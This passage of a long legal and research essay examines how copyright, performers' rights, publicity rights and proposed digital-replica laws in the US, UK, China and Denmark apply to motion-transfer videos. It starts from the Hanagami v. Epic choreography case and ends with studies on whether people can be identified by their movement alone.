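Hanagami alleged that the footwork, the tempo, and the movements of the limbs, hands, head and shoulders all matched. The judges thought this was enough for the case to continue.

The judges also rejected the argument that the four counts were too short to protect. A small part can matter a great deal to a work, and Hanagami said these counts were the most recognisable part of his routine, like the chorus of a song. In an earlier music case the court had found seven notes sufficient. The judges added that a short passage isn't necessarily simple, and that this one was fast, involved the whole body and needed highly trained dancers. Epic had argued that the Copyright Office wouldn't register the four counts by themselves. The court replied that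 Hanagami had registered the whole routine, and the question was whether Epic had unlawfully taken part of it.

The court ruled early in the case and assumed that Hanagami's allegations were true. It didn't find that Epic had infringed anything. It also left open how close a copy has to be to infringe. Some works get "broad" protection, which covers anything substantially similar. Works whose ideas can be expressed in only a few ways get "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copies. Hanagami asked the court to rule that choreography always gets broad protection, and it declined.

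No court settled these questions for Hanagami's dance. In February 2024, three months before the trial was due, the two sides asked the judge to end the case. Neither disclosed any terms, according to Radio X's *Choreographer ends copyright case against Fortnite maker Epic Games over dance moves* (2024). They ended it "with prejudice", according to Justia's *Choreographer Settles Copyright Lawsuit Concerning Fortnite Dance Emote* (2024), so Hanagami can't bring the same claim again.

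In *Ninth Circuit Revives Choreography Copyright Claims Over Fortnite Emotes*, law professor Eric Goldman called the ruling "a bummer result". He worries that people will claim copyright in recordings of their ordinary movements and threaten lawsuits to suppress the recordings or extract money. The Copyright Office's exclusions should eventually defeat most such claims, and the court's reasoning relied on the difficulty of the steps, but Goldman is concerned about the cost of fighting the claims until then. The judges also wrote that courts should generally be reluctant to dismiss copyright claims for lack of similarity at the outset, and a defendant who can't get an early dismissal may pay to settle a weak claim.

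### Applying the ruling to a motion-transfer video

Suppose a user uploads ten seconds of Hanagami's routine and a picture of a cartoon bear, then posts the resulting video. At the tempo of the disputed passage, ten seconds is about 20 counts, five times as many as he accused Epic of copying.

A copyright owner must prove that the work was copied and that the copy is substantially similar in its protected elements. Copying is often hard to prove because two choreographers can arrive at similar steps independently. With motion transfer, the user's upload proves the copying, if the owner can obtain the tool's records. Motion transfer tools also reproduce a routine's timing, pathways, transitions and limb movements together, and developers compete on how accurately they do this. Even if a court gave the routine only thin protection, a close transfer might well count as virtually identical.

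The trial judge's view of choreography as poses might have helped the user, since a pose sequence is a list of poses. The Ninth Circuit objected to that view because static poses don't capture the flow of movement, but a pose sequence at 30 frames a second does. Putting the movement on a new body doesn't seem to help the user either, since the appeals court let the claim against Epic proceed even though its emote showed a cartoon figure in a different setting.

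The synthetic video would match the original choreography less closely if the tool garbled the hands or the user kept only two or three common steps. Copyright claims over many popular clips would fail before the two dances were even compared, because the original is a social dance or a simple routine, which copyright does not protect.

### Fair use

The user's best defence is probably fair use, which allows some unlicensed uses of protected work. The Ninth Circuit didn't consider it, because Epic's motion was about similarity. Judges weigh four factors:

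1. the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new
2. the nature of the original work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is
4. the effect on the market for the original

The second and third factors weigh against the bear video, because dance is creative and motion transfer copies all the movement in the clip. The purpose is more debatable. A new figure changes how the dance looks, but in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a new look doesn't settle the matter when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original. Parody has a better chance if the joke is partly about the original. A video that mocks the solemnity of "Storm" by giving it a cast of dogs might qualify. A video that uses the dance to mock Elon Musk is harder to defend, because any dance would have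 worked.

Fair use depends partly on whether the use harms the market for the work. Given the offers Romain Gavras received, a company that used the dance in "Storm" in an advertisement without paying would be depriving someone of a plausible fee, so it would probably lose on fair use. A fan video rarely deprives anyone of a fee, so a private joke might well qualify as fair use, and few choreographers would sue over one.

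### Whether the toolmaker is liable

A choreographer who can't find an anonymous user may prefer to sue the company behind the software. That claim depends largely on who supplied the dance. If an app offers a routine as a preset, the company has chosen the dance, copied it and sold animations of it, much as Hanagami accused Epic of doing. An app like Baby Dance AI Video would be in this position if its routine were complex enough to protect.

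If the user uploads the clip, the company can argue that the user made the copy. The Supreme Court's 1984 decision on video recorders protects the makers of products with substantial lawful uses, and motion transfer has many, such as animating a character with your own dancing. But in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held companies liable when they promote their products as a means of infringing. A toolmaker that advertised its software with unlicensed copies of "Storm" would be taking a serious risk, while one that only knew some users were uploading the film would be much safer.

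Lawsuits against AI companies may clarify some of this, though the best-known ones aren't about dance. Disney and Universal are suing the image-generator company Midjourney over the pictures it produces (Center for Art Law, *Framing the Future*, 2025). Davies (2026), in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance’s ‘pervasive copyright infringement’*, reported that the studios' trade association had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter about Seedance 2.0. A federal judge in New York has let a proposed class action against Runway go ahead, in which YouTube users accuse the company of scraping their videos to train its AI (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). That case could matter to dancers who posted videos that ended up in training sets, whether or not they composed the steps.

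By early December 2026, no choreographer appeared to have taken a motion-transfer case to judgment. Everything above about how a court would treat such a case is therefore a prediction based on *Hanagami*, which binds only federal courts in the western states.

### The position in the UK

UK law offers similar protection with fewer formalities. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats dance as a kind of dramatic work and protects it once someone has recorded it. The UK has no copyright register, so a choreographer can sue without registering the work first. The Act does not expressly exclude social dances, although a very simple routine might not be original enough to qualify. Infringement means taking a "substantial part" of the work, and judges consider the importance of the part more than its length.

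British courts have had few dance cases, but *Norowzian v Arks*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1999, comes close. A director had made a short film of a man dancing and edited it with jump cuts, so the man seemed to move in ways nobody could. He sued over a Guinness advertisement that showed another dancing man in the same style. The judges accepted that the film was a dramatic work, but the director lost because the advertisement had borrowed his style and editing technique, which copyright doesn't protect. Motion transfer, by contrast, usually keeps the original film's movements and drops its style.

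UK law has no exception as flexible as fair use. The closest is "fair dealing" for caricature, parody or pastiche, which might cover the dogs in "Storm" but is unlikely to help an advertiser who only wants to use a good dance.

### Who owns the dance

The person who composes a choreographic work is normally its first copyright owner. The main exception is a work made for hire. In the US, an employer owns what an employee creates as part of the job. Someone who commissions a freelancer owns the work from the start only if it falls into certain categories, such as a contribution to a film, and both sides have signed a written agreement that it is made for hire. Otherwise the freelancer keeps the copyright until they sign it away. UK employers also own what their employees create as part of the job, but a client who commissions a freelancer generally needs a written transfer to own the copyright.

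Martha Graham, a founder of modern dance, died in 1991 and left her estate to her friend Ronald Protas, who later fought the Martha Graham Center in court over who owned her work. In 2004 a federal appeals court in New York held that the dances she had made as the Center's employee were works made for hire, so she had never owned them and could not leave them to Protas. Two years later the same court found enough evidence that she had assigned the copyrights in other dances to her own organisation. Both sides claimed the rights through Graham, and the dancers who had performed her works for decades were not among the claimants.

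A case filed in March 2026 raises the same question about music videos. Darrin Henson, who choreographed the dance for NSYNC's "Bye Bye Bye", is suing Sony Music for licensing it to the makers of the film *Deadpool & Wolverine* and then to Epic Games for an emote. Sony argues that it can license the dance because it owns the video. According to Moran, in *Darrin Henson's exclusive rights to his choreography*, Henson says he never signed a work-for-hire agreement or transferred his rights. Moran thinks the legal principle favours Henson, because owning a film doesn't automatically mean owning the works in it. The Copyright Office also notes in its manual that a film and its choreography can have different owners. The outcome will depend on facts that were still in dispute in April, such as the terms of Henson's contracts.

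If Moran is right, the two modes of motion transfer may need different permissions. Replacing the dancers in a video copies both the film and the choreography, so a user would need permission from both owners. Animating a new character copies the dance but little of the film, so the choreographer's permission matters more. If Gavras had accepted one of the licensing offers for "Storm", the company would still have needed to check whether Jalet had signed over the rights to the dance.

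Copyright in choreography does little for a dancer who only performs. Ranade (2026), in *From Tyla to Kung Fu Dancebots*, suggests that it could help protect human workers as robots learn to dance, and lists backup dancers among the most threatened. It could help them indirectly if choreographers refused to let machines perform their work or insisted on hiring people. But a backup dancer usually owns none of the choreography. Hanagami, for example, sued alone over a routine that five groups of dancers had performed.

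Some dancers have a copyright claim as choreographers. Many people who post dances online made up the steps themselves, and they own the copyright in whatever part is protectable. Dancers who invent movements in rehearsal, as is common in contemporary companies, might argue that they are joint authors. This is hard to establish in US courts, which generally ask whether everyone involved intended to share authorship, and a choreographer with sole billing will deny having intended that.

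Copyright Office staff are also supposed to judge a dance separately from its performance, ignoring how well or distinctively the people in the submitted video perform it. Motion transfer copies one dancer's performance, including details the choreographer never asked for, such as a late accent or an unusually high jump. Copyright in the choreography doesn't give the dancer any claim to those details, so a dancer who wants to be asked or paid for them has to rely on a contract or on separate rights in performances and likenesses. If the dance is a solo from an 1890s ballet, the steps are in the public domain, so there may be no one who holds rights in the choreography to ask for permission.

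## Legal rights in a performance and in a likeness

In many countries, a dancer who films herself performing a public-domain solo has performers' rights in that performance. US law mostly lacks these rights, but most states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to commercial use of their identity. Both kinds of right are older than motion transfer, and legislators in the US and Denmark have been writing laws aimed at digital replicas. A dancer can hold any of these rights without having choreographed the dance.

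### Performers' rights

The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, which took effect in 2020, sets minimum rights for people who perform on film or video. It covers actors, musicians, dancers and others who perform artistic works or folklore, so a folk dancer qualifies even though nobody can own the dance. It also covers performers who improvise such works. Parkour is a harder case, because it is doubtful that a run over rooftops is an artistic work.

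For at least 50 years, member countries must let these performers decide whether anyone may copy their recorded performances, directly or indirectly, or post them online. Performers also have a right to be named, unless the manner of use dictates leaving the name out, and can object to distortions that would harm their reputation. However, a country may provide that the rights over copying and online posting pass to the producer once a performer agrees to appear on film, unless their contract provides otherwise.

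China, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Kuaishou make leading motion-transfer tools, belongs to the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances. The US and the UK signed the treaty but had not ratified it by early 2025. Members only have to protect citizens and residents of other member countries, so a Japanese dancer can rely on the treaty in China, but an American dancer living in the US can't.

US federal law gives musicians some control over recordings of their live shows but has no equivalent for dance or acting. Actors have tried copyright instead. Cindy Lee Garcia acted in what she thought was an adventure film, but the producer dubbed over her lines and used the footage in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video that brought her death threats. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that she had no copyright in her five-second performance in someone else's film.

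UK law gives performers more protection. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers performances of drama, dance and mime, as well as variety acts and "any similar presentation". A film fight counts as part of a dramatic performance, and Jason Paul could at least argue that a filmed parkour run resembles a variety act. Anyone who copies a recording of a substantial part of a performance, or posts it online, needs the performer's consent, and agreeing to be filmed doesn't settle what happens to later copies. The right generally lasts 50 years, but performers can sell it, and film producers usually ask them to. Performers also have a right to be named in live performances and sound recordings, but not in film or video.

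### Whether a pose sequence copies the performance

Suppose a user in London downloads a dancer's clip, uploads it to a motion-transfer tool and posts a video of an invented character doing her dance. The dancer has a reasonable claim because the user copied the recording at least once before using the tool, but a court might award her only what a licence to copy the clip would have cost. She probably wants to stop the finished video or be paid for it. For that, she has to show that the video also copies her performance, even though it contains no pixels from her clip.

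The wording of the 1988 Act helps a dancer whose movement drives synthetic video. The Act defines a film as a recording on any medium "from which a moving image may by any means be produced", and a recording of a performance includes a film made indirectly from another recording of it. Software extracts a pose sequence from a recording of her dancing and can produce a moving image from that sequence. On this reading, both the pose sequence and the synthetic video are recordings of her performance.

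A performer can also argue that motion transfer differs from the imitation the law tolerates. Performers' rights have never stopped impressionists, because an impressionist studies someone else's performance and then gives a new one, whereas in motion transfer nobody performs a second time.

One argument against treating a pose sequence as a recording of a performance is that a recording preserves how something looked or sounded, while a pose sequence discards the performer's appearance. In an early ruling in the *Norowzian* case over a Guinness advertisement, a High Court judge held in 1998 that copying a film means copying the recorded images themselves, so reshooting a scene doesn't copy the film. He was ruling on film copyright, but the performers' part of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 uses the same definition of a film.

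The EU's top court took a slightly different approach in *Pelham v Hütter* (2019), a dispute over a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track. It held that a musician who alters a sample until listeners can't recognise it has not reproduced the recording. Either side could cite this ruling. Nobody would recognise the dancer in the synthetic video, but people who know her clip might well recognise the performance, and the test in *Pelham* was whether listeners could recognise the recording.

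The dancer's reading of the Act may also cover too much. If someone watched her clip and wrote the dance down in Benesh notation, the score could count as a recording of her because others can produce moving images from it, though few people would call it one. She could reply that notation leaves out most of what was individual about her dancing, such as a slightly late turn, while a pose sequence at 30 frames a second keeps it. The British actors' union Equity seems to doubt that the existing rights reach this far, as it has campaigned since 2022 for Parliament to extend them to synthetic imitations.

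No UK court appears to have decided whether a synthetic video driven by a dancer's recorded movement copies her performance. Her argument that it does looks strongest where the tool follows her whole clip closely, and much weaker where the clip is only training data. Even if a court accepted that argument, a joke video might be lawful, because the parody exception in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also covers performances.

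### Identity without a face

The right of publicity protects a person's identity, so a claim over a pose sequence depends on whether people can tell who the performer is, not on whether the sequence is a recording. California's statute lists a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and its courts also recognise a broader common-law right. In three Ninth Circuit cases, people successfully relied on that broader right even though their faces never appeared.

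*Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974) concerned a cigarette commercial that used a photograph of racing cars. Viewers couldn't see the driver Lothar Motschenbacher's features, and the advertisers had changed his car's number from 11 to 71 and added a spoiler with the brand name on it. The judges sent the case back for trial because the car's markings, including a distinctive white pinstripe, had led some viewers to recognise it and infer that he was driving.

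*Midler v. Ford* (1988) began when Bette Midler turned down a car commercial. The advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The court held that advertisers take something that isn't theirs when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

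*White v. Samsung* (1992) concerned an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The court decided that the robot was not a "likeness" of Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, but that Samsung might still have used her identity. The judges imagined another robot, bald and dressed in Michael Jordan's uniform, dunking one-handed with its legs spread like scissors and its tongue hanging out. They wrote that each feature would mean little alone, but that any basketball fan would recognise Jordan from all of them together. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to addressing movement, but the judges treated Jordan's pose as one clue among several.

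A lawyer could argue from *Midler* that a famous way of moving is like a famous voice. Bruno Mars would have a plausible claim if an advertiser transferred one of his stage routines onto an invented character. Most driving performers aren't widely known, and *Motschenbacher* suits them better, because the plaintiff could rely on some people having recognised him. A dancer with 50,000 followers might find a few who would recognise her, if movement alone is enough for that.

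People can recognise a dance without recognising the dancer. Viewers who see dogs performing "Storm" will think of the film, and perhaps of Yung Lean, but almost certainly not of any one of the dancers behind him.

A few state statutes go further than California's. Illinois protects any attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary viewer. Indiana's list of protected attributes includes gestures and mannerisms, the closest US law comes to an express right in movement. The Indiana statute covers only people whose identity has commercial value, and it exempts films and several other kinds of creative work, so it would mostly help performers against advertisers and merchandise sellers.

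Courts have been less receptive when the copied movement appears on a figure that looks nothing like the performer. A judge dismissed the saxophonist Leo Pellegrino's publicity claims over *Fortnite* because the characters didn't look like him or do what he does for a living. The judge considered the use transformative and therefore protected as free speech. By contrast, in 2011 a California appeals court let the band No Doubt pursue a claim over the game *Band Hero*. The game's maker had used motion capture sessions with the musicians to build avatars that looked and moved like them, and players could make the avatars perform other artists' songs.

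Federal copyright law can also override a publicity claim, because states can't create rights equivalent to copyright. In *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), a California court rejected a claim by film actors because they were trying to control the use of their recorded acting. A dancer who objects to the reuse of her recorded movement is in much the same position. Her claim is stronger if she objects that an advertiser exploited her identity, but then people must be able to recognise her.

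There is a reasonable argument against extending the right of publicity to styles of movement. When the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *White*, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote in dissent, "Overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it". Dancers share styles, and a publicity right in a style would belong to whoever the public associates with it. Jalaiah Harmon created the Renegade dance, but the public did not associate it with her during its first months of popularity.

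### The NO FAKES bill

The main federal proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), its sponsors had introduced three earlier versions since 2023, none of which passed. Senators introduced the current bill on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September. It appeared not to have passed either chamber by early December, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January.

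The committee's amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), sets several conditions for a digital replica. It must be:

- "newly created" and "computer-generated"
- "highly realistic"
- "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual"
- part of a recording, image or video in which that individual didn't actually perform, or an altered version of one in which they did, where the change affects the performance's "fundamental character"

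A motion-transfer video is newly created and computer-generated. A lifelike invented person would count as highly realistic, though a cartoon bear probably wouldn't. Replacement mode fits the last condition well. If A$AP Rocky's team did turn Jason Paul into Rocky, the result is a version of a video in which Paul performed, fundamentally changed by removing him. But Paul would still not meet the definition, because nobody could readily identify the figure on screen as his visual likeness.

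His only way round this is to argue that distinctive movement is part of a person's visual likeness, which the bill doesn't define. That seems unlikely to work. In *White*, the judges distinguished likeness from the broader concept of identity and ruled for White only on identity. The bill uses the narrower term and, unlike Indiana's statute, doesn't include gestures or mannerisms.

The bill as introduced gave people the right to authorise the use of their likeness "in a digital replica", and a performer might have argued that this covered feeding a recording of them into the software. The committee may also have closed off this more inventive argument, because the amended version covers the use of a replica "embodying" the likeness, which puts the focus on the finished video.

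In a motion-transfer video, the bill mainly protects the target. If someone posted a realistic copy of "Storm" with Elon Musk in it, Musk would have a right to object unless the exception for satire and parody applied, but the dancers would have no such right.

People whom viewers can recognise would get substantial protection. A living adult could license a replica for at most ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For someone under 18, the limit would be five years and a court would have to approve the licence. These rules wouldn't apply where a union agreement already covers digital replicas. Makers of general motion-transfer tools would face little risk of liability, because a toolmaker would be liable only if its product is mainly designed or marketed to replicate specifically identified people without permission, or has little other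 commercial use.

According to Piracy Monitor, the bill would preempt future state laws on digital replicas. Depending on how courts interpret that preemption, it might prevent states from later giving performers a right in the movement they supply for synthetic video.

### State replica laws

Several states already have replica laws in force, and these also depend on whether the person is recognisable. California's law on replicas of dead celebrities, which took effect in 2025, uses nearly the same definition as NO FAKES. Illinois's law covers a replica only if a reasonable person would believe it shows a particular individual's voice, image or likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended the state's existing protection of names, photographs and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones, but did not do the same for movement.

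New York's law on dead performers lists dancing among the professions it covers. As passed in 2020, it defined a digital replica as a performance so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe it was that individual's and no one else's. A dance transferred to an invented face would not have met that definition. New York strengthened its consent rules for the dead in December 2025.

New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026. An advertiser may therefore have to reveal that a dancer is synthetic without having to mention the real dancer who supplied the movement. California and New York also void some vague contract clauses about digital replicas, but this helps only performers who have signed such a contract.

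### Denmark's proposed protection

Denmark's proposal is the one most likely to help a driving performer. In June 2025 most of the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add two protections to the copyright act, one for everyone's personal characteristics and one for artists' performances. A draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture (2025) set the start date at 31 March 2026, and a later draft moved it to 1 July. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year. The bill still included the protection for artists' performances.

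The 2025 draft has the clearest wording, though the October bill may have changed it. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) translates the draft's section on performers as requiring consent before anyone makes available "realistic, digitally generated imitations" of a performing artist's or entertainer's "artistic performance". The protection would last until 50 years after the performer's death.

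Unlike the US definitions, this definition describes an imitation of the performance and doesn't mention a face, a voice or whether anyone can identify the performer. Because it covers imitations, a dancer wouldn't have to prove that a pose sequence was copied from a recording. If software moves her routine onto an invented character and the result closely reproduces her dancing, she can argue that it is a realistic imitation of her performance.

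Her claim could fail on the word "realistic", which might mean true to her dancing or that viewers would take the video for a real performance by her. The political agreement published by the Danish Ministry of Culture supports the second meaning. It describes the harm to artists as the copying of their personal characteristics, including voice and appearance, in manipulated versions of their performances. The politicians evidently had in mind fake recordings of known artists. Danish courts often consult a law's preparatory documents, so this background could matter a good deal. The dancer has a reasonable case, but she could lose.

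If the performers' section did not protect her, she could try the general protection, which covers realistic imitations of "personal characteristics". The agreement gives voice and appearance only as examples, so a highly individual way of moving might qualify. That would again depend on whether people can recognise her by it.

Under the draft, the performers' section applies only to citizens and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), while the general protection applies to everyone. An American dancer living outside the area would therefore have only the general protection, which is less suitable.

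The draft covers making an imitation available to the public, so a user who keeps the video private would not violate it. Satire and parody remain legal in principle, though Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that this exception doesn't extend to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Enforcement would run through the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets people report illegal content to platforms for removal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This would help a dancer who wants an anonymous user's video taken down more than one who wants to be paid for it.

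### One routine under each law

Suppose a dancer performs a routine that someone else composed and posts the clip. An advertiser transfers her movements to a lifelike invented character with a different face and no voice, and publishes the video. She has not signed away any rights. The answers below assume that she meets each law's nationality rules. Where the answers are uncertain, they are predictions, because courts have not yet decided a case like hers.

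| Right | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover her? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Treaty | In force in member countries, including China | Possibly | Whether the video reproduces her recorded performance "in any manner or form" |
| UK performers' rights | In force | Yes for copying her clip; uncertain for the finished video | Whether a pose sequence is a recording of her performance |
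| California right of publicity | In force | Unlikely, unless she is known for how she moves | Whether viewers identify her, and whether copyright overrides the claim |
| Indiana right of publicity | In force | Possibly, for a signature gesture | Whether her identity has commercial value |
| NO FAKES | Bill, blocked on the Senate floor in September | No | The character is not identifiable as her |
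| Replica laws in California, Illinois, New York and Tennessee | In force | No | They protect a recognisable person, and the first and third mainly cover the dead |
| Denmark, artists' performances | Bill, introduced in October | Possibly | Whether "realistic" describes the dancing or the dancer |
| Denmark, personal characteristics | Same bill | Probably not | Whether her way of moving is a personal characteristic |

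## Whether movement alone can identify a person

Publicity rights and digital-replica laws mostly apply a recognisability test, which protects a performer only if people can identify the result as that performer. Some video-game contracts have a similar condition, that the performer be "objectively identifiable". Motion transfer removes the performer's face, hair, clothes and name, so she can usually meet such a test only if her movement identifies her. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people can sometimes be identified by movement alone, depending on who is looking and what they can compare the movement with.

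### Recognising people from moving dots

In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached lights to people's main joints and filmed them so that viewers saw only moving dots. These point-light displays closely resemble a pose sequence without lines between the joints, so they are a good stand-in for what motion transfer copies.

In *Recognizing friends by their walk* (1977), James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski showed dots tracking the movement of six walkers to people who knew them. The viewers named the right walker 38% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, so the dots helped, but most of the answers were still wrong.

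*Recognizing People From Their Movement* (Loula, Prasad and colleagues, 2005) tested recognition from walking and other actions, including dancing and boxing. Participants were best at recognising themselves and did better than chance with friends, but not with strangers. Dancing and boxing were easier to recognise than walking, probably because the mechanics of walking are much the same for everyone, while dancing leaves room for personal choices. Dancers in a group routine have fewer such choices because they are all aiming for the same steps on the same counts. Telling apart the boys in "Storm" would therefore be much harder than the tasks in these experiments.

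Body proportions could also have helped the viewers, since dots on a tall person are further apart. Coste, Bardy and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding identity from motion*, removed that clue by standardising the body shape. Fifteen volunteers, none of them expert performers, improvised swaying movements with their feet planted. Each then watched 144 clips of seven moving dots, including 18 of their own movement. On average, they would have rated a clip of themselves as more likely to be them than a clip of somebody else about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best participant scored 94% and the worst 53%.

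Coste and colleagues note that skilled dancers, musicians and athletes often move in more individual ways than other people, so performers may be easier to recognise than these volunteers. But the studies are small, and the participants knew who might appear, unlike someone scrolling past a synthetic video.

### Identifying people by machine

Gait recognition software compares a recording of someone walking with reference recordings of known people. The usual score is how often its top match is the right person. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses only 184 numbers per frame, which describe how the joints of the body and hands are bent. It leaves out body size and shape, much as a good motion-transfer tool does.

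The software's top match was right 67.8% of the time on a benchmark that, according to *DPAGait* (2026), contains 1,050 people. Random guessing would almost never be right. Using the hands alone, the software was right 25.4% of the time, which matters because newer motion-transfer tools copy finger movements. Adding the outline of the body raised the score to 90.6%.

The results were much worse in other tests. On a harder benchmark that mixes many walking conditions, the joint data alone identified the right person 10.9% of the time. When Duan and colleagues trained the software on one dataset and tested it on another, the score was 13.7%. All of these tests used walking, and a model trained only on walking may do badly on a dance.

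*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023) covers 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a virtual reality game in which people slice blocks in time to music, somewhat like dancing. The headset and two controllers recorded their movements. With about five minutes of reference data per player, the software identified 94% of players from 100 seconds of new movement and 73% from ten seconds.

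Later results are more mixed. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, and another study that reached 78.5% across five different games. In the paper's own test, 71 people played *Half-Life: Alyx* for about 45 minutes on each of two days. Software trained on the first day's play ranked the right player higher on the second day as it was given more footage, and a ten-second dance clip provides very little.

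These percentages aren't comparable because the number of candidates differs. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion privacy in virtual and augmented reality, point out that 50% accuracy is no better than guessing when there are two candidates. With 55,000 candidates, a guess would be right about 0.0018% of the time. Of the 62 papers in the review that tried to infer something about users from their motion, only three used full-body movement, so there is least evidence about the kind of data that motion transfer copies.

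### Identifying the driver of a synthetic video

*Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a direct test of whether movement alone can identify a person. To allow footage to be published without exposing the people in it, the researchers replaced them with different-looking people doing the same things, much like motion transfer in replacement mode. A gait recogniser then tried to match one half of each original clip with the other half of its altered version. With at most 50 clips, guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

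| Version of the video | Correct gait matches | Similarity of pose to the original (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% | – |
| People replaced by an existing tool, ReGenHuman | 70.2% | 0.878 |
| People replaced by the team's tool, MOSAIC | 42.6% | 0.535 |

MOSAIC hid people better but copied their poses less closely. Commercial motion-transfer tools aim for close copying, so the figure for ReGenHuman is probably the better guide to them. That figure may still be too high for this purpose, because both halves came from the same clip and the recogniser could have matched the activity or the camera angle as well as the person. On a second set of videos, filmed in a museum, the recogniser matched only 18.8% of the originals, too few to learn much from.

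In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) replaced the appearance of pedestrians in footage. Gait matching fell by about half, from 24.7% to 13.0%, even though each person's pose sequence was meant to stay the same.

Faces may reveal more about who is moving. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can tell who is driving a synthetic talking head when several people drive the same face. Given clips of about 2.6 seconds, the software would rank a video with the right driver above one with an impostor about 88% of the time, where chance is 50%. The 35 people in the test were not in the training data. The software was meant to protect the person depicted by catching impostors who control that person's avatar, but a driving performer could use the same technique to show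 that the expressions were hers.

Developers try to keep such traces out of the result, but *IM-Animation* (2026) acknowledges that its method can't fully guarantee this for facial expressions.

### What viewers see in transferred movement

A performer can shape how a character comes across without being identifiable. In *Personality Perception in Human Videos Altered by Motion Transfer Networks* (2024), Yurtoğlu, Doğan and colleagues had 47 people rate the personalities of speakers in 50 silent clips from TED talks. For each of five traits, the team chose speakers rated high, low and neutral, and used motion transfer to put one speaker's movement on another's body. Thirty people then compared 25 pairs of the resulting videos.

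Viewers judged extraversion more by movement than by appearance. When an extraverted speaker's movement drove the image of a reserved one, viewers found the result more extraverted than the reverse combination. They judged agreeableness and neuroticism by appearance. Their ratings of openness depended partly on movement, and their ratings of conscientiousness barely changed.

The participants were mostly students and their relatives, and the clips showed only upper bodies. Still, the result supports the claim that a synthetic video depends on the driving performer, because a producer who wants a lively character gets much of that liveliness from the performer. The result doesn't help with a recognisability test, because many people move in a lively way.

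### What retargeting, blending and cleaning up remove

Retargeting removes some or most of the performer's body proportions, depending on the tool. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Nikolaus Troje and two colleagues taught people to recognise seven walkers from moving dots, then standardised the walkers' size, shape and walking speed. Standardising shape or speed made recognition worse. Even with all three changes and a new viewing angle, people identified the walkers correctly nearly three times as often as they would have by chance. Retargeting normally preserves timing, so it should remove less identifying information than Troje's team did.

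Cleaning up recorded movement means smoothing jitter and correcting errors. Coste and colleagues found that the best predictors of how similar two people's movements looked to viewers were where their bodies went and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. Smoothing reduces jerk, so it probably removes some of what makes a performer recognisable but keeps the overall path of the movement.

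None of these studies tested blending, which combines the movements of several performers. Its effect on identification should depend on how the animator does it. Averaging two dancers' movements would blur both. Combining one dancer's arm movements with another's leg movements would keep part of each, and Duan and colleagues' result for hands suggests that a part can be enough for software to make some matches. A dancer's colleagues might find it harder to recognize the dancer in the mixture.

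### Identifiable by whom

If a rule protects "identifiable" performers without specifying who must be able to identify them, a court will have to decide. For most driving performers, the answer determines whether the rule protects them.

Software needs reference recordings to identify a person by movement. A dancer who has posted hundreds of clips has already supplied plenty, so software could plausibly pick her out from a list of candidates, at least when the synthetic video is long and follows her movement closely. Searching a whole platform for her movement would be much less reliable. If the software wrongly accepted one unrelated video in a hundred, it would flag 1,000 unrelated videos in a search of 100,000.

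Colleagues, like the friends in the dot experiments, are familiar with how the performer moves, and they also have a trained eye. A choreographer might recognise a dancer by a slightly late turn. Colleagues also know who was at the recording session, or have seen the original clip, so they may name the right person without recognising her movement. A court might accept this kind of recognition, since the viewers in *Motschenbacher* identified the driver by his car.

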